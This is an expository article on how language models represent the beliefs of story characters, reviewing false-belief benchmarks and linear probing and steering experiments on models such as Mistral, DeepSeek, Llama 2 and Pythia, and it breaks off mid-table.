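# How language models represent the beliefs of characters and other agents

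## Background: false-belief stories and ways of reading a network

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Much of the text it learns from is about people who are mistaken, lying or playing a part, so to predict well, the model needs some way to handle claims that are true from one person's point of view but not from another's. Researchers have begun to look inside these networks to find out whether they represent these points of view separately, and if so, where and in what form.

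In a short false-belief story, Anna leaves a blue cup on the shelf and goes out. While she is away, Ben paints it red. On her way home, Anna believes the cup is blue, although it is now red. A capable model can correctly answer both what color Anna thinks the cup is and what color it actually is.

Four things are easy to confuse here. The character's belief is that the cup is blue. Story reality, which some papers call the oracle's view, is that the cup is red, whether or not anybody in the story knows it. Learned knowledge is the set of facts a network has from training, independently of the text it is given. It includes nothing about this particular cup, but if Anna also believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, learned knowledge is enough to show that she is wrong. Learned knowledge can also differ from story reality, as in a fantasy where Sydney really is the capital. The fourth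 is the model's output, which also depends on the question and the instructions. A model instructed to speak as Anna will write "blue", and that answer doesn't show what the network has computed about the cup's actual color.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to check a model's statements against its internal state. Some AI safety researchers hope to find a truth direction, a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates true statements from false ones, and to use it to learn what the network represents as true even when its output is false. If the direction instead tracks the view of whichever character the text is about, it will mark "blue" as true for Anna's cup, and people will mistake her belief for the network's. Such errors would be concentrated in texts where someone is wrong or dishonest, which are the texts people most want to use the method on.

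### The false-belief task

Psychologists have studied the same separation in children for more than forty years as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people and to predict their behaviour from them. The standard test is the false-belief task, a story in which a character (the protagonist) misses a change in the world, followed by a question about what that character believes or will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave the task its classic form in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells it. Maxi and his mother store chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi goes out to play. His mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. None of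 the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith adapted the task using two dolls, Sally and Anne, and the Sally-Anne test became the best-known version.

Maxi's belief has to be false for the test to work. If he had stayed in the kitchen, he would correctly believe the chocolate was in the green cupboard, and a child could answer correctly by ignoring him and saying where the chocolate was. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers therefore often argue that true-belief questions need no theory of mind.

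A model can pass a test made up only of false-belief stories without tracking who saw what. The right answer is always the object's original location, so the rule "name the old place" is enough. Pairing each story with a near-identical one in which the protagonist watches the move fixes this. Sean Trott and co-workers wrote such a set in 2023, with 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, or 192 passages in all. The versions vary whether the protagonist is present, whether the last sentence uses "thinks" or an action ("goes to get the book from the"), and which location is mentioned first and which last, so word order alone doesn't reveal the answer.

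### How models do on it

According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, and the stronger GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe that study in *Understanding Large Language Models*, along with a reply by Tomer Ullman. Ullman took a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", which misleads a person who cannot see inside, and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to the person. A later analysis by Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappear once the text states that a person can see what is in a transparent bag, so some of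 the errors arose because the model did not infer that the person could see inside.

The models in this exchange are now old, but newer ones show the same fragility. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the 192 passages through 41 open-weight models, meaning models whose internal parameters anyone can download. They compared the probability each model gave to the old location with the probability it gave to the new one. In 14 of the 41, the protagonist's presence or absence reliably shifted those odds, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The best models reached 74.5% and human readers 82.7%. Accuracy rose by roughly eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The sample left out closed commercial models, so the results don't show how the strongest models perform.

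An average of that kind can hide a lot. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the same passages and split the scores by wording. These are their figures for three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model family, at the end of its main training phase:

| Model size (parameters) | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, action verb | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, action verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
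| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

When the wording uses "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model is right on 94% of false-belief stories but wrong four times out of five when the protagonist has watched the move. The word "thinks" pushes the answer towards the old location whatever the protagonist saw, so the model can do well on false-belief stories without following who saw what. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest this happens because people tend to say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong, and "Alex knows" otherwise. Human readers show the same bias, and Trott and colleagues found it to be about as strong in humans as in the median model.

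Models may also do well on a false-belief test because they have seen similar stories before. For *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) built StorySim, which generates stories by moving characters between rooms at random, apart from a few events that the experimenter fixes. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on a Sally-Anne story, but 75% and 87% respectively on random stories of the same length. The paper's 2026 revision compares belief-tracking with world-tracking in stories of 100 events. One belief question is "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The matching world question, about where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her, has the same answer but doesn't mention belief. Most models did clearly worse on the belief questions, though the Qwen 3.5 models did about equally well on both kinds. GPT-5.4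 and the much older GPT-4 were only nine points apart on the belief questions.

The world question specifies which event to look for, but for the belief question the model must work this out. Part of that gap in performance may therefore come from an extra search step that has little to do with reasoning about minds. In related StorySim tests, many of GPT-4's errors were replies that there was not enough information, and many of R1's came from running out of space while reasoning. Still, models that can follow Alice's movements have evidently read the story, so simple inattention does not explain why they get the question about Bob wrong.

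The stronger commercial models now make few mistakes on plain false-belief tasks. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how much knowing an object's true location biases a reader's predictions about a character who doesn't know it. GPT-5 assigned close to 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the one that actually held the object. The older GPT-4o ranged from 43% to 77% depending on the condition.

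Models make these errors again in harder formats. Slater and colleagues had models move objects and send characters in and out of rooms to create beliefs, such as Liam's false belief that Ava was in the break room. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of cases and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its success varied more than theirs with the setting of the story. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two players a profession each and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this nearly every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it too struggled unless it was prompted to reflect on the other player's knowledge. Weaker models often treated their own private information as if their partner also had it. The study used only ten scenarios, so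 its success rates are rough estimates, and the makers of these models have since released stronger ones.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can answer a question correctly with a faulty picture of what the characters believe. In its example, Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but get wrong where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball to be. The benchmark therefore asks models to write out every character's beliefs. The best score for extracting them was 61.6 out of 100, with penalties for both omissions and inventions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the reference lists after checks on 21 stories that people had annotated, so the benchmark contains some of that model's mistakes. Even so, answers alone cannot show whether a network has tracked a belief or reached the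 right word some other way.

### Looking inside

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, the network then computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. For the word "cup" in Anna's story, the activations might come to encode, among many other things, that the cup is now red.

The layers do not start afresh each time. Each one reads from a running vector at its token's position and adds its own result to it, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

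$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. An early layer might add to "cup" that it is a household object, and a later one its colour. Because the parts simply add up, it makes sense to look for a single piece of information as a direction within the sum.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. For example, when the text mentions the cup again, a head might copy "red" from the sentence about Ben's painting.

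A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. For a yes-or-no label it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ holds the activations, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. To find out whether a network encodes Anna's belief, a researcher collects activations from hundreds of such stories, labels each with what the protagonist believes, fits the weights on some of the stories and tests them on the rest. A probe only reads. It leaves the network's computation as it was.

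To steer a model, a researcher changes its computation by adding a chosen direction $v$ to the activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \lambda v$, and observes the output. Kouwenhoven and colleagues made a "think vector" from the difference in activations between paired passages that were identical except that one ended with "thinks" and the other with an action verb. They then added the vector while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model read passages from a scenario not used to make it. In the middle layers, adding it to passages with an action verb raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

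The two passages in each pair describe the same events and the same belief, so the vector can hardly contain information about who saw what, yet it improves false-belief scores. In any steering experiment, a higher false-belief score may therefore reflect only a general push towards the old location. Testing the steered model on matching true-belief stories would help distinguish such a push from better tracking of beliefs.

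An interchange intervention is more specific, because the new numbers come from a real run of the network on another text. Suppose that in text A Ben paints the cup while Anna is out, and in text B he does it in front of her. Asked for the colour Anna has in mind, the model answers "blue" for A and "red" for B. The researcher now runs B again but overwrites some of its activations with those from the same place in A. If the answer flips to "blue", those activations carried something that the answer depends on. A common measure of success is

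$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{swapped}} - P_B}{P_A - P_B},$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "blue". With invented figures, if that probability is 0.95 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.77 after the swap, the effect is 0.8, so the swap has carried over four fifths of the difference. Researchers can also swap just a few directions within the activations, a low-rank subspace, and leave the rest of B untouched. This narrows down what carried the effect.

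### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that a piece of information can be decoded from the activations, but an intervention is needed to test whether the network uses that information to produce its answer. Van Duijn and colleagues call the difference between information being decodable and being used the causal gap.

A probe's success can be misleading in several ways. The words of Anna's story determine what she believes, and the activations preserve much of that text, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could work out her belief even if the network had not. Keeping the probe linear reduces this risk. But even a linear probe can rely on another feature, such as the colour that the text mentions first, if that feature correlates with her belief in the training stories. And a network may encode Anna's belief at some layer but use other information to produce its answer.

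Li and colleagues trained a small network in 2023 to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or a board. Probes could decode the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one, which was evidence that it used the board to make its predictions. Their probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the positions themselves instead of reading them from the network. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were enough if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe can therefore miss information because the researcher has labelled it in the wrong terms, and the same could happen with "what Anna believes".

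Van Duijn and colleagues consider both kinds of evidence sparse for beliefs. Such work requires access to a model's parameters, so it has mostly been limited to narrow tasks and small models, whose answers are the least reliable. Their main example is a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues fitted separate probes for the protagonist's belief and for story reality, then steered the model along the directions they had found. Even when an experiment shows that a network uses a state, deciding whether that state counts as a belief requires further criteria, which neither a probe nor a swap can supply.

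## Separate probes for the protagonist's belief and for story reality

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, ran the experiment that van Duijn and colleagues use as their main example. They tested two open-weight models of about seven billion parameters each, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, and both answered poorly. Mistral correctly identified what a mistaken character believed in 33 stories out of 100. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on questions of the same kind from the same collection, half of them about mistaken characters. GPT-5.4 scores 99%, and the open-weight Gemma 4 scores 93% when told to reason step by step. The 2024 scores are therefore out of date, but the experiment's design and the problems in interpreting its results are still relevant.

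### Four labels from one story

The stories come from BigToM, a collection introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 generated the collection by filling in a template 200 times. Each scenario has a character with a goal, something the character perceives at the start, an event that changes the situation, and a sentence about whether the character notices. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk while she is busy with something else. The story ends with Noor either seeing the swap or not noticing it.

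To train their probes, Zhu and colleagues added a plain statement to each story, that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. They fed the text to the model without a question or any instructions. Each text has two labels. The label $y_p$ says whether the statement is true as far as the protagonist is concerned, and $y_o$ says whether it is true in story reality. (Zhu and colleagues call the second the oracle's view and also treat it as the model's own belief, which is a further claim and needs its own argument.) Noor's story gives four combinations:

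| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | True for Noor ($y_p$) | True in the story ($y_o$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

The experiment needs both endings to distinguish Noor's belief from reality. If Noor always saw the swap, the two labels would always agree, and a probe for her belief could succeed by tracking reality instead. If she never saw it, the labels would always disagree, and the same probe would succeed with its output reversed. Across the whole table, the labels agree half the time, so knowing what is really in the pitcher doesn't help predict whether Noor would accept the statement.

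The design tests story reality less strictly. In all four rows the milk has been swapped, so the almond statement is always true and the oat statement always false. A probe can get $y_o$ right by recognising which statement describes the new situation. This is easy in BigToM because many of its events are mishaps, such as nets tearing, canvases getting ruined or a fox stealing the eggs. A classifier that marked every statement about damage as true would do well. Gandhi and colleagues also wrote control versions in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor works, and there the oat statement would be true. But the probes were trained on the versions in which the event does change something.

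### What the attention heads encode

Zhu and colleagues took the activations $x$ of every attention head at the last token of the text and fitted a separate linear probe to each head, $\hat{y} = \sigma(xW + b)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Training chooses the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over $N$ texts,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\log\hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\right],$$

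which penalises a probe most when it is confident and wrong. They did this once with $y_o$ as the label and once with $y_p$.

In Mistral, many heads predicted story reality accurately, and they were spread through most of the network except the first layers. The best, in layer 14 of 32, averaged 97.8% over 100 random divisions of the stories into training and validation sets. For the protagonist's belief, most heads did no better than guessing, and only a group in the middle layers passed 80%. That figure slightly overstates their accuracy, since the best head averaged 78.3% over 100 divisions. The ten best heads were all in layer 10. DeepSeek showed the same imbalance between story reality and belief.

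Zhu and colleagues interpret the imbalance as a bias towards reality inside the model, and suggest that it may explain the poor false-belief answers. The imbalance may also come from the labels. Reality follows from the statement alone, whereas Noor's belief depends on both the statement and whether she saw the swap, and neither fact alone predicts it. If a head carried both facts but never combined them, a linear probe for Noor's belief could get at most three of the table's four rows right (75%), and logistic regression would more likely end up near 50%. So a head that clearly beats 75% has done some of the combining. Zhu and colleagues test their ten best heads against a 75% baseline, and all ten pass, but by three points at most. All 100 divisions also reuse the same stories, so the narrow error ranges are little guide to how the probes would do on new ones.

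They also trained a probe to predict both labels at once. It treats the four rows of the table as four classes and gives each a probability:

$$\hat{y}_m = \mathrm{softmax}(xW_m + b_m)$$

The matrix $W_m$ holds one set of weights per class, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. The best head, in layer 12, averaged 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that single heads can encode both beliefs jointly, including whether the protagonist and the oracle agree.

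This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each class is one combination of statement and ending, so the four-way probe could succeed on a head that encoded those two facts separately and held nothing about what Noor believes. If the classes are the corners of a square, a straight line can cut off any one corner, but no single line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, which the probe for Noor's belief has to do. The published accuracies are consistent with this explanation. None of the ten best heads for the four-way probe is among the ten best for the protagonist's belief. A correct class also gives Noor's label, so the four-way probe on its best head gets her label right at least 79% of the time. Yet a direct probe for her label on that same head scored no more than 76.5%, the score of the tenth-best head for the protagonist's belief.

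Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks raised accuracy overall. Such networks can combine information themselves, so the increase doesn't show that the language model had already combined it. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues later repeated this kind of probing in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, with control tasks meant to rule out such confounds. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies the same pair of probes to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as input, and reports that a linear probe could recover the protagonist's perspective from many of its heads.

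### Steering along the probe directions

To find out whether these directions affect the model's answers, Zhu and colleagues borrowed a steering method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), where its inventors used it to make models answer more truthfully. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy, picked the best ones (16 in Mistral's case) and shifted the output of those heads every time the model produced a token. Normally each head $h$ in a layer produces a vector $a_h$, and a matrix $Q_h$ maps that vector back into the residual stream $x$. With steering, the heads of one layer change the stream to

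$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{h} Q_h\,(a_h + \alpha\,s_h v_h).$$

The last term is the steering, where $v_h$ is the chosen direction, $s_h$ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This term is added only for heads in the selected group.

They compared four directions. The first was random, as a control. The second, "+ protagonist", raises the estimated probability that the protagonist accepts the statement. The third, "− oracle", lowers the estimated probability that the statement is true in the story. The fourth, $+T_pF_o$, comes from the four-way probe and points towards the class where the statement is true for the protagonist and false in reality. In Noor's story, that class is the row where she misses the swap and the statement says oat milk.

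The test used 100 scenarios that had played no part in training the probes, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version, with a question about the character's belief and two possible answers marked a and b. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly:

| Model and direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unsteered | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
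| Mistral, random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, + protagonist | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral, − oracle | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Mistral, $+T_pF_o$ | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, unsteered | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, random | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek, + protagonist | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek, − oracle | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek, $+T_pF_o$ | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

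In Mistral, steering along the protagonist direction did not help. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a much stronger signal for reality overpowered the protagonist signal. Steering against the reality direction did have an effect, and the joint direction had the largest effect. The joint direction raised false-belief accuracy from 0.33 to 0.66 and the share of scenarios with both answers right from 0.31 to 0.58, but it lowered true-belief accuracy by ten points.

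DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy also rose, from 0.47 to 0.74, but the share of scenarios with both answers right hardly moved, from 0.37 to 0.38. The random direction produced a slightly higher share. The two versions of a scenario have opposite right answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right. The table implies that DeepSeek did this in 46 scenarios before steering and 61 afterwards, while Mistral's number fell from 66 to 35. DeepSeek's average over the two versions rose from 0.60 to 0.69, mainly because it almost stopped getting both wrong (17 scenarios before, one after), but its answers depended on what the character saw no more often than before.

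An appendix to the paper lists every answer that steering along the joint direction changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Of the 59 changed answers for DeepSeek, 48 moved towards the original state of affairs, as expected from the direction's definition. But 56 of the 59 moved from option b to option a, including all 11 that moved towards the new state. The steering therefore made DeepSeek more likely to pick the first option, whatever other effects it had.

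The "both" score does little to guard against a model's preference for one answer letter. In every scenario the appendix prints in both versions, the correct answer has the same letter each time, so a model that always picked "a" would get both versions right whenever "a" was correct.

Mistral's gains don't have this problem, since 18 of its 33 corrected false-belief answers changed to a and 15 to b. But in 13 of the 33, the unsteered answer had already described the belief correctly but given the wrong letter. For example, Tumelo, a fisherman, doesn't see a seagull tear his net. Unsteered Mistral answered that he believes the net is in perfect condition, which was option b, but labelled it a. If those 13 answers count as correct, the unsteered score is at least 0.46 and the gain falls from 33 points to at most 20.

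Steering turned ten of Mistral's correct true-belief answers into ones scored as wrong. Three of these still gave the right letter, but in a form that the scoring did not accept. Several of the others describe an earlier moment in the story. Hiro watches the wind snap the overgrown branches off his bonsai, but the steered answer is that he believes the tree has overgrown branches, with "(initially)" added. Ravi watches a monkey eat his mangoes, but the steered answer is that he still believes the ripe ones are there.

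If the joint direction contains two simpler components, "the character did not notice" and "the original state", adding it to a story in which the character did notice would produce both kinds of error. This would also explain why the same steering helped Mistral so much more. In the table, unsteered Mistral named the new state in about 81% of its answers and DeepSeek in about 63%. If Mistral's activations already differed somewhat between the two endings, weakening its strong preference for the new state would let that difference affect its answers. The "both" score would then rise even if the model got no better at tracking what characters see. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' "think vector" raises the same concern.

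The results do show that the joint direction influences answers about belief in a way that a random direction does not. Steering also did little damage elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, Mistral scored 57.5% without steering and 57.7% with it.

### Predicting actions and inferring beliefs from them

BigToM has two further tasks. In the action task, the model predicts what the character will do next, which requires inferring the character's belief. In the backward-belief task, the model sees the character's action and infers the belief behind it. For example, Mei, a pearl diver, spots a promising oyster, and then an octopus opens it and reveals that there is no pearl inside. The story leaves out whether Mei noticed but includes that she dives down to collect the oyster, so presumably she still expects a pearl. People also find this task hard, scoring 82% on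 true beliefs and 72% on false ones in Gandhi and colleagues' comparison.

Zhu and colleagues steered the models on both tasks with the joint direction they had found for ordinary belief questions, without refitting it. Each cell shows accuracy before and after:

| Model and task | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, action | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Mistral, backward belief | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.22 → 0.38 | 0.16 → 0.22 |
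| DeepSeek, action | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, backward belief | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.29 → 0.28 |

The transfer worked fairly well on actions, where accuracy rose nine or ten points on false beliefs and fell two on true ones. DeepSeek's "both" score also rose, which it had not done on the belief questions. There was little or no net gain on backward belief. Mistral gained 16 points on false beliefs and lost 18 on true ones, and DeepSeek gained seven and lost seven. Directions fitted to the backward task itself increased both the gains and the losses without improving the trade-off. Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose to 0.44 and its true-belief accuracy fell to 0.61.

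All three tasks reuse the same scenarios and much of the same wording, so some transfer between them is expected. A harder test used ToMi, an older collection of stories in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects around. Heads that did well on one collection tended to do well on the other (their accuracies had a correlation of 0.86), although the directions were less alike than between the BigToM tasks. Steering Mistral with the BigToM direction raised its accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, but raised its overall score only from 66.0% to 67.9%. The direction therefore also works on stories in another style, though most of the benefit is again on questions where the character's belief is false.

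Zhu and colleagues also found that activations along the joint direction depend most on the words about the character's goal and first actions, the event that changes things, and whether the character noticed it. A reader would need the same facts to work out what Noor believes. But a direction that represented only "did not notice" and "the original state" would also respond to most of these words, so the measurement doesn't show whether the heads combine the two into a belief.

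## The probing result tested across model sizes, training and prompts

Zhu and colleagues read the attention heads of two models of about the same size, both already fine-tuned for chat, and worded every text the same way. The gap they found between story reality and the protagonist's belief might have been peculiar to those choices. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, varied the size, the training and the wording. Bortoletto and colleagues then added further controls for the final version, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, which came out in 2025. They used twelve models from two families:

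| Family | Base models (parameters) | Fine-tuned models | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Chat versions of all three, trained on example answers and human feedback | 2 trillion tokens |
| Pythia | 70 and 410 million; 1, 6.9 and 12 billion | The 6.9-billion model, trained on instruction data | 300 billion tokens |

A base model is trained only to predict text, and fine-tuning then trains it to follow instructions. Both model families date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models.

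Bortoletto and colleagues used the same BigToM stories and two labels as Zhu and colleagues, but different probes. They fitted one probe per layer to the residual stream at the last token, which combines the output of the attention heads with that of the rest of the layer.

The paper is less clear about the wording of the statement. Its diagram shows "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", but the prompts in the appendix read "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". With the second wording, the label for Noor's belief is whether the whole sentence is true in the story, so a probe could predict it from a general truth direction without finding anything specific to Noor.

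### Size and fine-tuning

Probes could easily read story reality in every model. Their accuracy quickly approached 100%, and it reached 95% even for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that small models can represent an omniscient perspective. The 95% figure is weak support for this, because the same model does worse than guessing when it has to answer questions about the stories. As before, a probe can also get this label right just by recognising which statement describes the changed situation.

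The protagonist's belief was harder to read, and the results depended on model size. The best layers scored about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and about 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Only a score above 75% suggests that a layer combines the statement with what Noor saw, and of these two models only Llama 2 exceeded that threshold, slightly.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 29% in Llama 2 7B, which overtook the 13B base model, and by up to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Larger models gained less. The fine-tuned Pythia model only matched the 12B base model, at roughly 60%, and if the 26% describes its best layer, the base version did no better than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues also fit curves of accuracy against size. The Llama 2 curves fit almost perfectly, but each is based on only three models.

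### When belief-tracking appears in training

Bortoletto and colleagues think Llama 2 beat Pythia because it was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Work on training checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save as training proceeds, supports this. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2 on the 192 false-belief passages described earlier. Pythia stayed at chance at every checkpoint and size. OLMo 2 models train on at least ten times as much text. The 7B and 13B versions improved late in the main training phase, but the smallest one did not, so neither size nor data was enough alone. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used a different set of stories and found that models began to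 answer reliably between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning helped OLMo 2 13B most on false-belief passages that end with an action verb, where the word "thinks" cannot bias the answer. This is consistent with the higher probe accuracy in fine-tuned models. But the kind of fine-tuning matters. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction training weakened the bias caused by "thinks", while further training for reasoning strengthened it.

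Rivière and colleagues also asked plain questions about the events. OLMo 2 13B learned to report where an object was at the start and end of a story before it learned to report beliefs, and its answers about the object's location were more accurate. It tracked the characters less consistently. In one story, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge while David is out. When asked where Marta thinks the wine is, the model favoured the garage, although she had moved the wine herself. Across the passages, this error was more likely when the other character held a false belief.

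Rivière and colleagues measured only answers, but their result also matters for the probes. The BigToM labels concern one character per story, so a probe trained on them cannot distinguish "Noor is mistaken" from "someone here is mistaken". A model that mixes up David and Marta may encode only that someone is mistaken.

### The layers where each label becomes readable

In all the models, reality generally became readable in the first layers and the protagonist's belief in the middle ones. *CoSToM* (2026) reports a different pattern, with belief most readable at layer 2, desire at layer 4 and intention at layer 6. However, those results come from a persuader's side of a dialogue, and reading out a speaker's beliefs is a different task from judging whether a statement is true according to a character who may have missed something.

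In the earliest layers, the probes for the protagonist's belief scored below 50%, worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the probes learned accidental features of their training texts. They had trained every probe for up to 1,000 iterations. When they stopped after fewer than ten with Llama 2 7B-chat, accuracy rose to chance. They also found below-chance scores in these layers when they reproduced the earlier experiment, whose code replaces any such score with 50%.

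Overfitting alone would normally leave a probe's accuracy near chance on new texts. Accuracy below chance probably requires test texts that are related to the training texts. Each story has four versions, two with each label for Noor's belief. If three versions are in the training set and one is in the test set, two of the three have the opposite label from the test version. A probe that predicts the majority label from the story's training versions will then be wrong. The same overlap would inflate the reality probe's accuracy, because a statement keeps its reality label whichever ending the story has.

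### Could the probes have memorised the answers?

The residual stream of Llama 2 70B has 8,192 dimensions, and BigToM has only 200 scenarios. With that many weights, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred texts, including a meaningless one. Larger models also give the probe more weights, which could partly explain its higher accuracy on them.

The standard check is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced for probes that label parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "cup" is assigned label 17, every "cup" in the test set is also 17. The label says nothing about grammar, so a probe can only get it right by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

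$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes would have looked equally good if judged by accuracy on the real task alone.

Bortoletto and colleagues instead shuffled the belief labels among the texts, and report that the probes could not learn them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes control tasks in this looser form, as random labels for inputs. But shuffling is a weak test of memorising. Shuffled labels have no pattern that applies to new stories, so even a probe that had memorised its whole training set would score about 50% on new stories. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, control probes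 with shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a two-way task.

A stricter control ties the random labels to a feature the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that read a model's states at successive points in its reasoning. One of its controls gives every state at the same position the same random label, to test how well the probe could do from position alone. The equivalent for BigToM would be to give each story one random label, shared by all its versions.

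In a second, more informative check, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and kept only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy with fewer than a tenth of the original dimensions. A probe with so few weights can memorise much less, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results for the larger Llama 2 models. For Pythia, accuracy on the protagonist's belief was so close to chance that there was little to explain.

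Neither check accounts for the 75% accuracy that a probe can reach from uncombined facts. A probe that scores 80% beats shuffled labels by 30 points but beats that baseline by only five. Comparisons between layers need similar care. Hewitt and Liang found that the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points), probably because individual words were easier to identify from the first layer. Control accuracy also depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model.

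### Changing the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues repeated the probing with four changes to the text:

| Variant | Change | Effect on reading the protagonist's belief |
|---|---|---|
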